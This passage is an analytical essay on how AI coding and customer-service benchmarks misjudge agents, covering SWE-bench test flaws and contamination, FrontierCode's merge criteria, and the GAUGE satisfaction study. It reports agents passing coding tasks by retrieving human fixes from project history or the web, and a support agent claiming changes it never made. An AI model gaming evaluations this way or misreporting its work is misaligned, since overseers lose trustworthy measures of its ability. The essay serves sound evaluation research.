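| Estimate of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | Pass rate on sound tasks at 80.3% | Pass rate on sound tasks at 23.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents' review) | 531 | 56 | 73% to 100% | at most 32% |
| 249 (engineers' review) | 482 | 105 | 70% to 100% | at most 35% |

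The range from 70% to 100% is too wide to rank models a few points apart. The rise over eight months is harder to dismiss, because the pass rate on sound tasks must have at least doubled. Both conclusions assume that the reviewers found all the broken tasks. Reading the rise as a gain in skill also assumes that the agents worked out their own fixes.

### Remembered and retrieved fixes

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include both the problem and the human fix. This is called *contamination*. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

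OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each Verified task, using up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's identifier alone. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. These examples prove that the models remember some tasks but do not show how many passes depend on memory.

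Contamination makes overly strict tests more harmful. A capable model that wasn't trained on the Pylint fix will probably fail, while a weaker one that was may pass by reproducing the function's name. The tests can therefore rank models in the wrong order, as well as lower scores overall. OpenAI found less contamination in Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

An agent can also pass by looking up the fix instead of remembering it. Pro's standard set-up includes each project's full history, which contains the later human fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an analysis by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark. In more than 12% of the Pro runs that Datacurve reviewed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the agent passed by using commands that display the merged fix.

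Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding models, published a larger estimate in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read records of 731 Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max without knowing which had passed. By its count, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Agents found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project's history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

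Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell only 14 points when internet access was restricted. The model could apparently still pass about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, either by solving them or by remembering the fixes. The restriction may also have cut off legitimate help, such as documentation, in which case look-ups account for less than 14 points.

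A copied human fix is usually a correct patch, so it should pass the tests. But the pass isn't evidence that the agent could fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, which is what most people use the score to judge. Epoch AI removes the project history that postdates each issue and blocks network access during its runs. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions for Pro and warns that more powerful models may find other ways around them. Removing history and blocking network access don't affect what a model remembers from training.

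### A benchmark whose tests held up

Tests can be good enough that few wrong patches pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes debugging tasks made by inserting bugs into working programs. Experienced Python programmers examined 100 AI patches that had passed the tests and found none of them wrong. The researchers also submitted 216 passing patches for programming-contest problems, all of which differed from the original program, to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. With samples of this size, the true rates could be as high as about 4% or 5%, still well below the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified.

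The debugging benchmark's tests came from better sources than SWE-bench's. Some came from contests, whose organisers write tests to catch the many wrong solutions that competitors will submit. The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's tests mostly wanted to confirm that one particular fix worked. Tests from another of the debugging benchmark's sources exercise, on average, 99% of the branches (the alternative paths the code can take) in each program.

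The way the researchers built the tasks also helped. They kept an inserted bug only if the existing tests caught it. If a bug spanned several lines, they also tried partial repairs and discarded the bug if any of them passed the tests. This second check guards against incomplete fixes, which made up 35 of the 100 rejected patches that SWE-ABS examined.

Debugging is also easier to check than writing a program from scratch, because the agent starts with almost correct code and has fewer ways to go wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a false-accept rate of 6.5% for tests from the same contest source when models write whole programs. The four patches that LeetCode rejected had more unnecessary changes on average than the ones it accepted, which fits this explanation, though four is a very small sample.

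The LeetCode check covered only contest problems, which state exactly what the program should output for a given input. The issues in SWE-bench are often vaguer, so careful test-writing alone might not reduce its error rate as much. Even reliable tests measure only whether the code works. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the benchmark's single-line bugs, but only about 40% of its edits were necessary, even though it was told to change as little as possible.

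## A benchmark built around the merge decision

Every verdict in METR's review took a maintainer's time, and each new model needs new verdicts. FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark from June 2026, is designed to avoid this repeated work. Maintainers write down their criteria for accepting or refusing a patch in advance, and software and language models then apply those criteria to any number of patches. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's experiments among their reasons for building the benchmark. They claim that a maintainer would approve any patch that meets the criteria.

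### Writing the decision down

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks, which come from 36 projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They picked the tasks by hand, and some combine several pull requests. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. The agent also receives the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style, but has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

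The criteria cover six dimensions:

- *Behavioural correctness*: the patch solves the problem.
- *Regression safety*: the patch breaks nothing that worked before.
- *Mechanical cleanliness*: the code builds and passes the project's automatic style checks.
- *Test correctness*: the agent's own tests capture the behaviour that the task asks for.
- *Scope*: the patch touches only what it needs to.
- *Code quality*: the code follows the project's conventions, has a sound design and is easy to read.

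SWE-bench's tests cover only the first two. The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is a *blocker*, meaning that failing it would stop a merge. Correctness is normally a blocker, but a limit on scope or a performance requirement can be one too. Non-blockers include readability, which a maintainer might complain about without refusing the patch.

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If a task's criteria carry 100 points, a patch that clears every blocker but loses five points for style scores 95%. A patch that meets every criterion except a ten-point blocker scores zero rather than 90%. Cognition also calculates a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker.

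### How the grader checks each criterion

The grader tests behavioural correctness much as SWE-bench does, by copying test files into the project, running them and then removing them. It checks for regressions and style problems by running a command, such as the project's own build, and checking that it finishes without an error.

The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail. A test that passes there can't detect the problem. This catches empty tests, but a test can also fail on the unfixed code for a trivial reason. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on code that lacks it, even if the test doesn't check what the function does. A stricter check would run the agent's tests on several faulty fixes, like the mutants in SWE-ABS.

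A tool called mutagent uses a language model to deal with tests that are too strict. The model edits the tests, or the application code, so that details such as function names and error wording match the agent's version, and the grader then runs the tests. In the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, a tool like this could replace `get_annotation` with whatever name the agent chose. But if the model mistakes a real fault for a harmless difference and edits it away, a bad patch will pass.

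Scope limits specify which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check that a change stays inside, for example, a single function. For code quality, a language model reads the patch alongside a written instruction and gives the patch a score, which must reach a threshold.

### Two patches that behave alike

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. It then has to use this function for every warning in the code.

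Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
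std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output would give the same result for both. But if the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file while the others would still appear on the screen. The criterion is a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero.

This requirement is less arbitrary than the function name in the Pylint task, because an agent could infer it from the purpose of the change, which is to route all warnings through one place. But another maintainer might accept the patch, or ask for the correction in a comment and merge it a few minutes later. The program's users would see no difference today. The patch gets a zero, the same score as one that doesn't work at all, because one maintainer judged that the code might cause problems later.

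### Trying to fool the criteria

Each author tests their own criteria in two ways. They first play a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch accepted, which would reveal a gap in the criteria. They then write a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Cognition also asks Devin, the coding agent it sells, to find new ways to game the criteria.

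These exercises test directly for false accepts and false rejects, and the author knows the right verdict in advance. They would probably have exposed some of the faults in SWE-bench. A half-finished fix could have revealed the weak Seaborn test, and a correct fix without a function called `get_annotation` would have revealed the strict Pylint one. The method's weakness is that the person attacking the criteria also wrote them. An author who overlooked an unusual input once may well overlook it again. Devin's attempts help, and a second programmer who had not seen the criteria would help more.

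The author also writes four solutions that should earn different scores between 0 and 100%, because the criteria have to separate better patches from worse ones even when both work. The same person sets the weights and decides what score each solution deserves. If the scores come out as intended, the criteria reflect that person's judgement consistently, but another maintainer might still disagree with it.

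An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review every task, and researchers solve a random subset themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Human review alone is a weak guarantee of quality, because a reviewer reading a test can miss a flaw that would be hard to overlook if a bad patch passed. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that experts wrote the task descriptions and people verified the tests, yet OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks to be broken.

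### The 81% claim

At the start of the launch post, Lu and colleagues claim that their benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Further down, they claim 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. The second claim covers false negatives as well as false positives.

Cutting false accepts by 81% can be very different from cutting all errors by 81%. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 patches are good, and a benchmark accepts 20% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. It makes 120 false accepts and 20 false rejects, or 140 errors. Stricter criteria that cut false accepts by 81% would leave about 23. But if they also rejected 30% of the good patches, false rejects would rise to 120 and total errors to 143. Cutting both kinds of error by 81% would leave about 27.

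The figure comes from an analysis of *trajectories*, the records of agents' attempts. The text of the post does not give the number of trajectories or identify who decided which verdicts were wrong. It is also unclear what "wrong" means. Lu and colleagues define a false negative as a correct solution that the grader penalises. If "correct" means the code works, the zero for Opus 4.8's `LOG_WARNING()` patch is a false negative. If it means a maintainer would merge the code, someone has to make that judgement, ideally a maintainer who did not write the criteria.

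Lu and colleagues report no trial in which independent maintainers decided whether to merge the graded patches. They quote four maintainers who praise FrontierCode, but all four had contributed to it. They also conclude that its scores give the most accurate ranking available. Even a large reduction in errors doesn't establish this, because the remaining errors may affect some models more than others.

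Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because Cognition keeps the tasks private, though it offers to evaluate other companies' models. It does this to keep the tasks out of training data, which is sensible given how much of SWE-bench models had memorized, but researchers could find SWE-bench's faults because its tasks were public. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard data and is labeled "Not enough info".

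### Scores at launch and since

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at launch, with 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main, which adds the next 50 tasks, and 51.8% on Extended, the full set of 150, which implies about 87% on the 50 easiest. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on Diamond and, by the same arithmetic, about 79% on the easiest 50. The headline figure is therefore very low largely because it covers only the hardest tasks.

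Lu and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they ranked them by how often models failed, Diamond may include tasks with overly strict criteria as well as truly hard ones. Patches that clear every blocker can still lose points on other criteria, so the share of mergeable patches must be at least the 13.4% score and is probably higher.

Small differences between models are uncertain too. Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks) and reports the best average. Repeating the runs evens out luck in single attempts, but it doesn't add tasks. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of a 13.4% score could be as large as five percentage points. Choosing the best level also slightly favours models with more levels. Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose writers were involved in the project,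 reports that a developer asked about variance and reproducibility when the benchmark came out.

Version 1.1 was in use within a month. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on version 1.1's Main set, 12 points more than at the benchmark's launch. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from the benchmark or from how Cognition ran it. One change, according to Epoch AI, is that version 1.1 allows legitimate use of the internet but gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution.

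The latest version appeared on 27 October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects, including security fixes and performance improvements. The tasks have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. All eight models in the comparison score lower on it:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
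|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

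The scores now span 28 points instead of 11, which Cognition presents as an advantage. Wider gaps make it easier to tell models apart, but they aren't evidence that the order is right. A criterion that reflects one maintainer's taste will also separate models if some of them share that taste.

### Cognition's own models

Cognition has a commercial interest in what FrontierCode rewards. A month after the launch, it released its own coding model, SWE-1.7, and listed the model's FrontierCode score first among the benchmark results. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition had been developing its principles of good software engineering in evaluation through FrontierCode and was now applying them in training. All ten researchers named on FrontierCode's launch post also appear on the SWE-1.7 post. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the next model as coming within one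 point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost.

A company that trains a model towards its own idea of good code and then grades it by that idea is likely to see a good score, even if none of the benchmark's tasks were used in training. A rival model that writes in a different style could score lower, even if maintainers would find its code just as acceptable.

The published results give only limited support to this suspicion. SWE-2 ranks third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, so Cognition evidently didn't design the new version to flatter its product. Kimi K3, which Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, fell just as far, so the fall is not a clear sign that SWE-2 was over-trained for the old version. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. Its lead was between 4.5 and 5.8 points on three benchmarks in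 the same post that are outside the FrontierCode series. The extra training seems to have improved the model about equally on all five benchmarks.

SWE-1.7 gained more on FrontierCode 1.1 (12.2 points over the model it started from) than on two other benchmarks (8.8 and 4.3). But the starting model scored above 70% on those two, compared with 30.1% on FrontierCode, so it had less room to improve on them. None of these comparisons can rule out a subtler bias, because Cognition produced all the FrontierCode scores itself.

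### The price of richer criteria

FrontierCode can penalise a patch for faults that SWE-bench doesn't check for, but many of its criteria depend on opinion. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, which suggests how much such decisions can vary. FrontierCode grades every patch for a task against one maintainer's view, so the same patch is likely to get much the same verdict every time. This makes the grading more reliable, but other maintainers may still disagree with it.

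Under the zero rule, a mistake in a single blocker can give an acceptable patch a score of zero. Suppose each blocker wrongly fails an acceptable patch 2% of the time, independently of the others. With ten blockers, about 18% of acceptable patches would score zero. With 14, roughly the increase that came with version 2.0, about 25% would. Keeping false rejects rare therefore requires more accurate blockers as the list grows.

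Version 2.0 also puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but the agent should infer. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose prompt lists which features to leave out and requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. Such a detailed prompt leaves little to argue about, but few users write one. With a shorter prompt, the maintainer has to decide what the agent should have inferred, and maintainers would disagree about whether fixing the second bug is within the patch's scope.

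Three of the grading methods use language models to adapt tests, check the location of changes and judge code quality. Lu and colleagues do not name the models or report how often their verdicts match those of maintainers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors in these steps may not affect all the agents equally. Lu and colleagues limit the risk by preferring ordinary tests wherever a test can decide the matter. A model's verdict can lower a patch's score by a few points if it concerns a non-blocker, or to zero if it decides a blocker.

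The scores also lack a human baseline. METR could interpret its acceptance rates because the maintainers had reviewed merged human patches in the same way. Lu and colleagues report no equivalent figure, and the merged patches might not score well. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its audits often found edge cases that the original code overlooked, including one security vulnerability. FrontierCode may therefore demand better code than maintainers do, in which case a score of 45.5% understates the share of a model's patches that they would merge.

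Cognition could check this by grading the original merged changes against its criteria. It could also ask maintainers who did not write the criteria which patches they would merge from a mix of passing and failing ones, without showing them the scores. Two maintainers for each patch would be better than one, because how often they disagree would show how closely any fixed criteria could be expected to match a maintainer's decision.

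## Satisfied customers whose problem was not solved

Developers can test a software patch by running it, but they can't test a customer-service conversation that way, so they often rely on satisfaction instead. They check that a model judge gives high scores to conversations that people like, and then use the judge to decide which version of a support agent to release. *GAUGE*, by the Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), tested this practice on simulated customer-service conversations by comparing satisfaction ratings with a direct check of whether the agent had done what the task required. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that human raters were satisfied with.

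### Checking the database

The conversations use tasks from τ²-bench. Its predecessor, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), introduced the basic design. The agent receives a company's written policy and tools for reading and changing its database. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy doesn't let her do both, so she asks for whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy and her wishes allow only one final state of the database, with the return registered and nothing else changed. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent passes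 only if both checks succeed.

This evaluator does not measure the customer's mood. In one airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking, a correct answer that the customer may well dislike. The database check also misses some mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent breaks the policy if it registers a return without asking the customer to confirm it, but the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked.

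*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the retail and airline tasks and added a telecoms domain. Bodhwani and colleagues used 114 retail and 50 airline tasks. Fixed rules decide every result on the airline tasks. On retail tasks, a language model also checks statements about the conversation, but it changed the result in only 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

### What each rater could see

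Bodhwani and colleagues compared the database check with three kinds of rating, all on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rater | Evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (three people) | The messages only | How did the service feel? |
| Satisfaction model | The messages only | The same, answered in the role of an ordinary shopper |
| Informed judge | The messages, the tool calls and the customer's goal | Did the agent follow policy and solve the problem? |

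Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each filled both model roles, under different instructions. The informed judge was instructed to put policy first, so it should give a low score to a polite agent that changes the database without confirmation. The panel of three rated 150 conversations without knowing which agent was involved or whether it had succeeded, and the raters agreed well with each other.

### 23 of 40, and the base rate

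The panel was satisfied with 40 of the 150 conversations, meaning it gave them an average rating of at least 5. Agents had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), almost the same rate as in the full sample, where they failed in 86 of 150 (57.3%). In this sample, the panel's satisfaction therefore did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded.

The panel was satisfied with 17 of the 64 successes and 23 of the 86 failures, which is 27% of each. If those rates held for other agents, an agent that solved every problem and one that solved none would both satisfy the panel 27% of the time. Lee and colleagues' formula for imperfect judges would then multiply the true success rate by about zero, so no correction could recover that rate from such ratings.

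Bodhwani and colleagues also test whether at most 20% of the conversations each rater accepts are failures, the limit they set for a valid evaluator. This test is less informative because, where 57% of conversations fail, a rater with some ability to spot failures could still far exceed that limit.

The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. None of these ratings rose noticeably with success, but the answers were so similar that they are little more than a single measure of whether the conversation felt good.

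The two language models' scores correlated with the panel's satisfaction at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. AI judges are usually evaluated by their agreement with people, so a developer could easily miss the problem and consider these models excellent.

In one retail conversation, a customer called Yusuf Rossi asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, small, v-neck and polyester. The agent reported that it had made both modifications, and he ended the chat satisfied. But the agent had left one of the orders unchanged, although 12 of its 13 tool calls were correct. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

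### A judge that sees the tool calls

The informed judge did better on a larger set of 3,691 conversations by 25 agents. The agents failed in 40.2% of all conversations, but in only 20.0% of the 1,460 that the judge rated 5 or higher.

The judge was also strict. By the same figures, it approved only about 53% of the conversations that passed the database check. Some of these rejections are probably mistakes, but others may be correct, because the judge, unlike the database check, can penalise an agent for skipping a confirmation.

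The contrast with the panel is less sharp than it looks, because the 57.5% and the 20.0% come from different sets of conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues also give figures for all the raters on what appear to be the panel's own 150 conversations:

| Rater | Satisfied with | Of those, failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Satisfaction model (Claude Opus 4.8) | 84 | 50 | 59.5% |
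| Satisfaction model (GPT-5.5) | 126 | 75 | 59.5% |
| Informed judge (Claude Opus 4.8) | 63 | 30 | 47.6% |
| Informed judge (GPT-5.5) | 57 | 29 | 50.9% |
| All conversations | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

The informed judge still does better, but here its approval lowers the failure rate by only six to ten points. A developer who released an agent based on these approvals would be wrong about half the time.

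In three comparisons, the conversations that the satisfaction model liked failed less often than conversations overall. On the larger set, 32.7% of them were failures, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. The figures were 52.9% and 68% in a separate retail experiment, and 69.8% and 79% when the researchers repeated it with a different model playing the customer. Bodhwani and colleagues compare the 52.9% and 69.8% with their 20% ceiling and conclude that the gap persists. But all three rates are below the overall failure rates, so the satisfaction model had picked up a little about success. The claim that satisfaction carries no information at all rests mainly on the human panel.

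Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's reliability depends on the evidence it is given, not on how capable the model is. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because the informed judge received a different question as well as more evidence. A further experiment could separate the two effects by asking both models whether the agent had solved the problem and showing the tool calls to only one.

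Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, give a cleaner example of why the kind of evidence matters. They study programs that AI agents write to check other agents' work. One of their rules is that the database overrides the dialogue when both are relevant to a requirement. In a banking task, the agent has to verify the customer's identity and record that it did so. They took a successful run and deleted the step that records the verification. The agent still asked for the customer's date of birth and address in the chat, and a checking program written without the rule accepted this as proof. The program written with the rule rejected the run because the record was missing.

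A judge that sees the evidence may still not use it well. The informed judge could see every tool call from the T-shirt conversation and still gave it 7 out of 7. To catch the missing order, it would have had to check the calls against the request one order at a time. But in an airline conversation where the agent made the wrong rebooking, an informed judge based on GPT-5.4 gave 1 out of 7, while the satisfaction model gave 7.

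### Ranking 25 agents, and ranking two similar ones

A company choosing between agents may not care how accurately each conversation is scored if the average scores rank the agents correctly. On the larger set, the informed judge's average scores ranked the agents almost as their pass rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The agents passed between 28% and 87% of their tasks.

Correlation is easy to achieve across such a wide range of pass rates, but companies rarely need help choosing between an agent that solves 30% of problems and one that solves 80%. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 87 pairs of agents whose pass rates differed by less than ten percentage points. The judge preferred the agent with the lower pass rate in 27 of these pairs (31%), while random choice would have done so in about half. In the other 211 pairs, the judge did so less than 1% of the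 time.

Three of the agents illustrate both the judge's strength and its limits:

| Agent | Pass rate | Satisfaction model | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 5.60 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 5.57 | 5.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 5.97 | 5.00 |

The satisfaction model barely distinguishes an agent that fails most of its tasks from one that passes three-quarters of them. The informed judge separates those two easily but ranks GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.6, whose pass rate was 13 points higher. Despite its weakness on that first pair, the satisfaction model ranks about 84% of all agent pairs correctly. Agents that solve more problems tend to make a better impression, even when the impression from a single conversation is a poor guide to whether the problem was solved.

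Some of the 31% may come from noise in the pass rates, which have standard errors of three to six points. If one agent passes 84% of its tasks and another 80%, each with a standard error of three points, there is about a one in six chance that the second agent is better. If it is, and the judge prefers it, the judge is right but its choice is still counted as an error.

Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation because the five scoring methods they tried got different pairs wrong. All five reversed only four of the 60 close pairs that at least one method reversed. Elsewhere, they say averaging fails because the judges reverse the same pairs, and they attribute the limit to the resolution of the database check. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Running more tasks with the closest agents would show how many of the 27 reversals are genuine. The estimate is imprecise in any case,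 with a 95% range from about 12% to 50%.

The judges' scores also depend on who made the agent. Relative to other agents, Claude agents scored 0.75 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge than with GPT-5.5. Opus may have scored Claude agents too high, or GPT-5.5 may have scored them too low. Either way, a company that releases any agent scoring above 5 could reach a different decision by changing the judge.

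### Agents broken on purpose

Bodhwani and colleagues also built agents they knew were bad. They ran 12 versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with the same prompt and tools but different settings. Eight worked more or less normally, and the other four had severe limits, such as a very low cap on the length of each output or on the number of steps in a conversation.

| Version | Pass rate | Human panel | Satisfaction model | Informed judge |
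|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working versions (average) | 65% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Limit of six steps | 0% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Three other crippled versions (average) | 7% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The version limited to six steps never completed a task, yet the panel liked it slightly more than the average working version. Each of its messages seemed helpful, and the conversation stopped before the agent reached the step that mattered. Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction as nearly flat across the versions, but this is true mainly of the six-step one. The panel rated the other three crippled versions clearly lower.

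That makes the panel's overall result odder. The 150 conversations seem to come from these 12 versions in roughly equal numbers. If so, the crippled agents supplied more than half of the failures, and most of those got low ratings. Satisfaction could then be unrelated to success overall only if the panel rated the working agents' failures higher than their successes. Tasks in which the agent should refuse may explain this. Raters may dislike a correct refusal and like a conversation in which the agent breaks the rules to help. Separate ratings for those tasks would test this.

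The crippled agents also made one very simple signal, whether the conversation ended normally, look better than it is. It tracked the versions' pass rates slightly better than the informed judge did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.80, but the researchers had crippled these agents by cutting them short. Among the larger set of ordinary agents, 96.5% of failed conversations ended normally, so the signal would have missed them. A developer can use it to detect that an update has started cutting conversations off, but not for much else.

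### Attempts at repair

Bodhwani and colleagues tried several ways to correct the evaluator's known errors. They adjusted the scores for the type of customer, because impatient and cooperative customers produce different ratings. The correlation with pass rates rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to make the adjustment. When they made the adjustment without one type of customer and tested it on that type, the correlation was 0.68, slightly worse than with no adjustment.

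Averaging four judges didn't help either. The combined score reversed 27 of the 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single judge.

Letting the evaluator decline to choose did help. If the difference between two agents' scores was small enough to be noise, the researchers counted the pair as undecided. Among the close pairs that remained, the error rate fell from 31% to 14.8%, but the evaluator ranked only 31% to 49% of the close pairs. The lower end of that range is 27 pairs, and four errors among 27 would give 14.8%, so the improvement may rest on very few cases.

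Abstention identifies the comparisons for which a company needs better evidence, such as a run with the database check or a trial with customers, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the candidates apart. Bodhwani and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use the judge for routine comparisons and repeat the full check when they change the judge, the simulated customer or the kind of agent, or when the candidates are close.

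### How much weight the panel can bear

With only 40 satisfied conversations, sampling error alone could put the true failure rate among such conversations anywhere from about 42% to 72%. At 42%, satisfaction would be a useful though weak sign of success. The correlation across all 150 conversations is stronger evidence because it uses every rating. It was −0.15, with a plausible range of about −0.30 to 0.01, which leaves little room for a positive link in this sample.

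The sample was also stratified: the researchers deliberately chose its mix of conversations, so its 57% failure rate doesn't estimate how often real agents fail. If satisfaction were equally uninformative at a company whose agent fails 10% of its customers, about 10% of the satisfied customers there would have an unsolved problem, not 57.5%.

Bodhwani and colleagues offer a second test from mathematics tutoring, in which people rated their own conversations with an AI tutor. Of 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. One person gave 10 out of 10 to a tutor that worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes and then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The researchers don't report how often the tutors were wrong in the other conversations, so the 12 errors are evidence that satisfied users can be misled, but not that satisfaction is uninformative.

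The panel's members were annotators who read synthetic chats and had no orders of their own. They were told to rate the feeling of being served, and warned that "an agent can feel great yet not actually solve your problem". They could not see whether the order had changed, so a weak link between satisfaction and success is partly a result of the design. A real customer might discover the mistake when the parcel arrives, so companies that send their surveys later might get very different ratings.

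The database check makes mistakes too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review an agent's work on 112 τ²-bench retail tasks. The experts disagreed with 11 official verdicts, eight of them false rejects and three false accepts. In one false reject (which involves flights, although the audit covered retail), the customer asks what her other trips will cost after she cancels two. The agent correctly answers $708, but the check requires $1,628, which includes the cancelled trips. In one false accept, the customer wants to return two orders and the agent just hands the conversation to a human. The agent passes because the expected result happens to be an unchanged database.

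Zhang and colleagues tested the check on 146 airline and banking tasks by submitting slightly wrong solutions, such as ones missing a step. The check accepted at least one wrong solution on 33 tasks. On 24 other tasks, all of them airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 of them. Those 23 are nearly half of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues had already found the same weakness in the original τ-bench.

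If a tenth of the verdicts were wrong at random, a strong link between satisfaction and success would look about a fifth weaker but would still be visible. Systematic errors are more worrying. When an agent passes by doing nothing, the database check records a success, but the raters are probably dissatisfied. Enough cases like that could cancel out a real tendency for good service to please people.

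The model playing the customer can also cause a task to fail. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations with an earlier simulator and found that it made errors serious enough to prevent success in 12% of retail chats and 13% of airline chats. Whether simulated customers behave like real ones is a separate question. These failures count against the agent, although it may have served the customer well. Bodhwani and colleagues do not claim that people would agree with the database check. An expert review of the 150 verdicts would take days and would show how much of the gap comes from errors in the check.

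### Satisfaction as a target of its own

A company could reply that satisfying customers is a legitimate goal in itself. For that goal, the panel's rating is a fairly direct measurement and the database check is a poor proxy. If two agents correctly refuse the same request, one curtly and the other with an explanation and an alternative, the database ends up in the same state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which also grades agents by the final state, acknowledges that this method overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Bodhwani and colleagues also accept this point, and recommend that companies check both satisfaction and success before a release.

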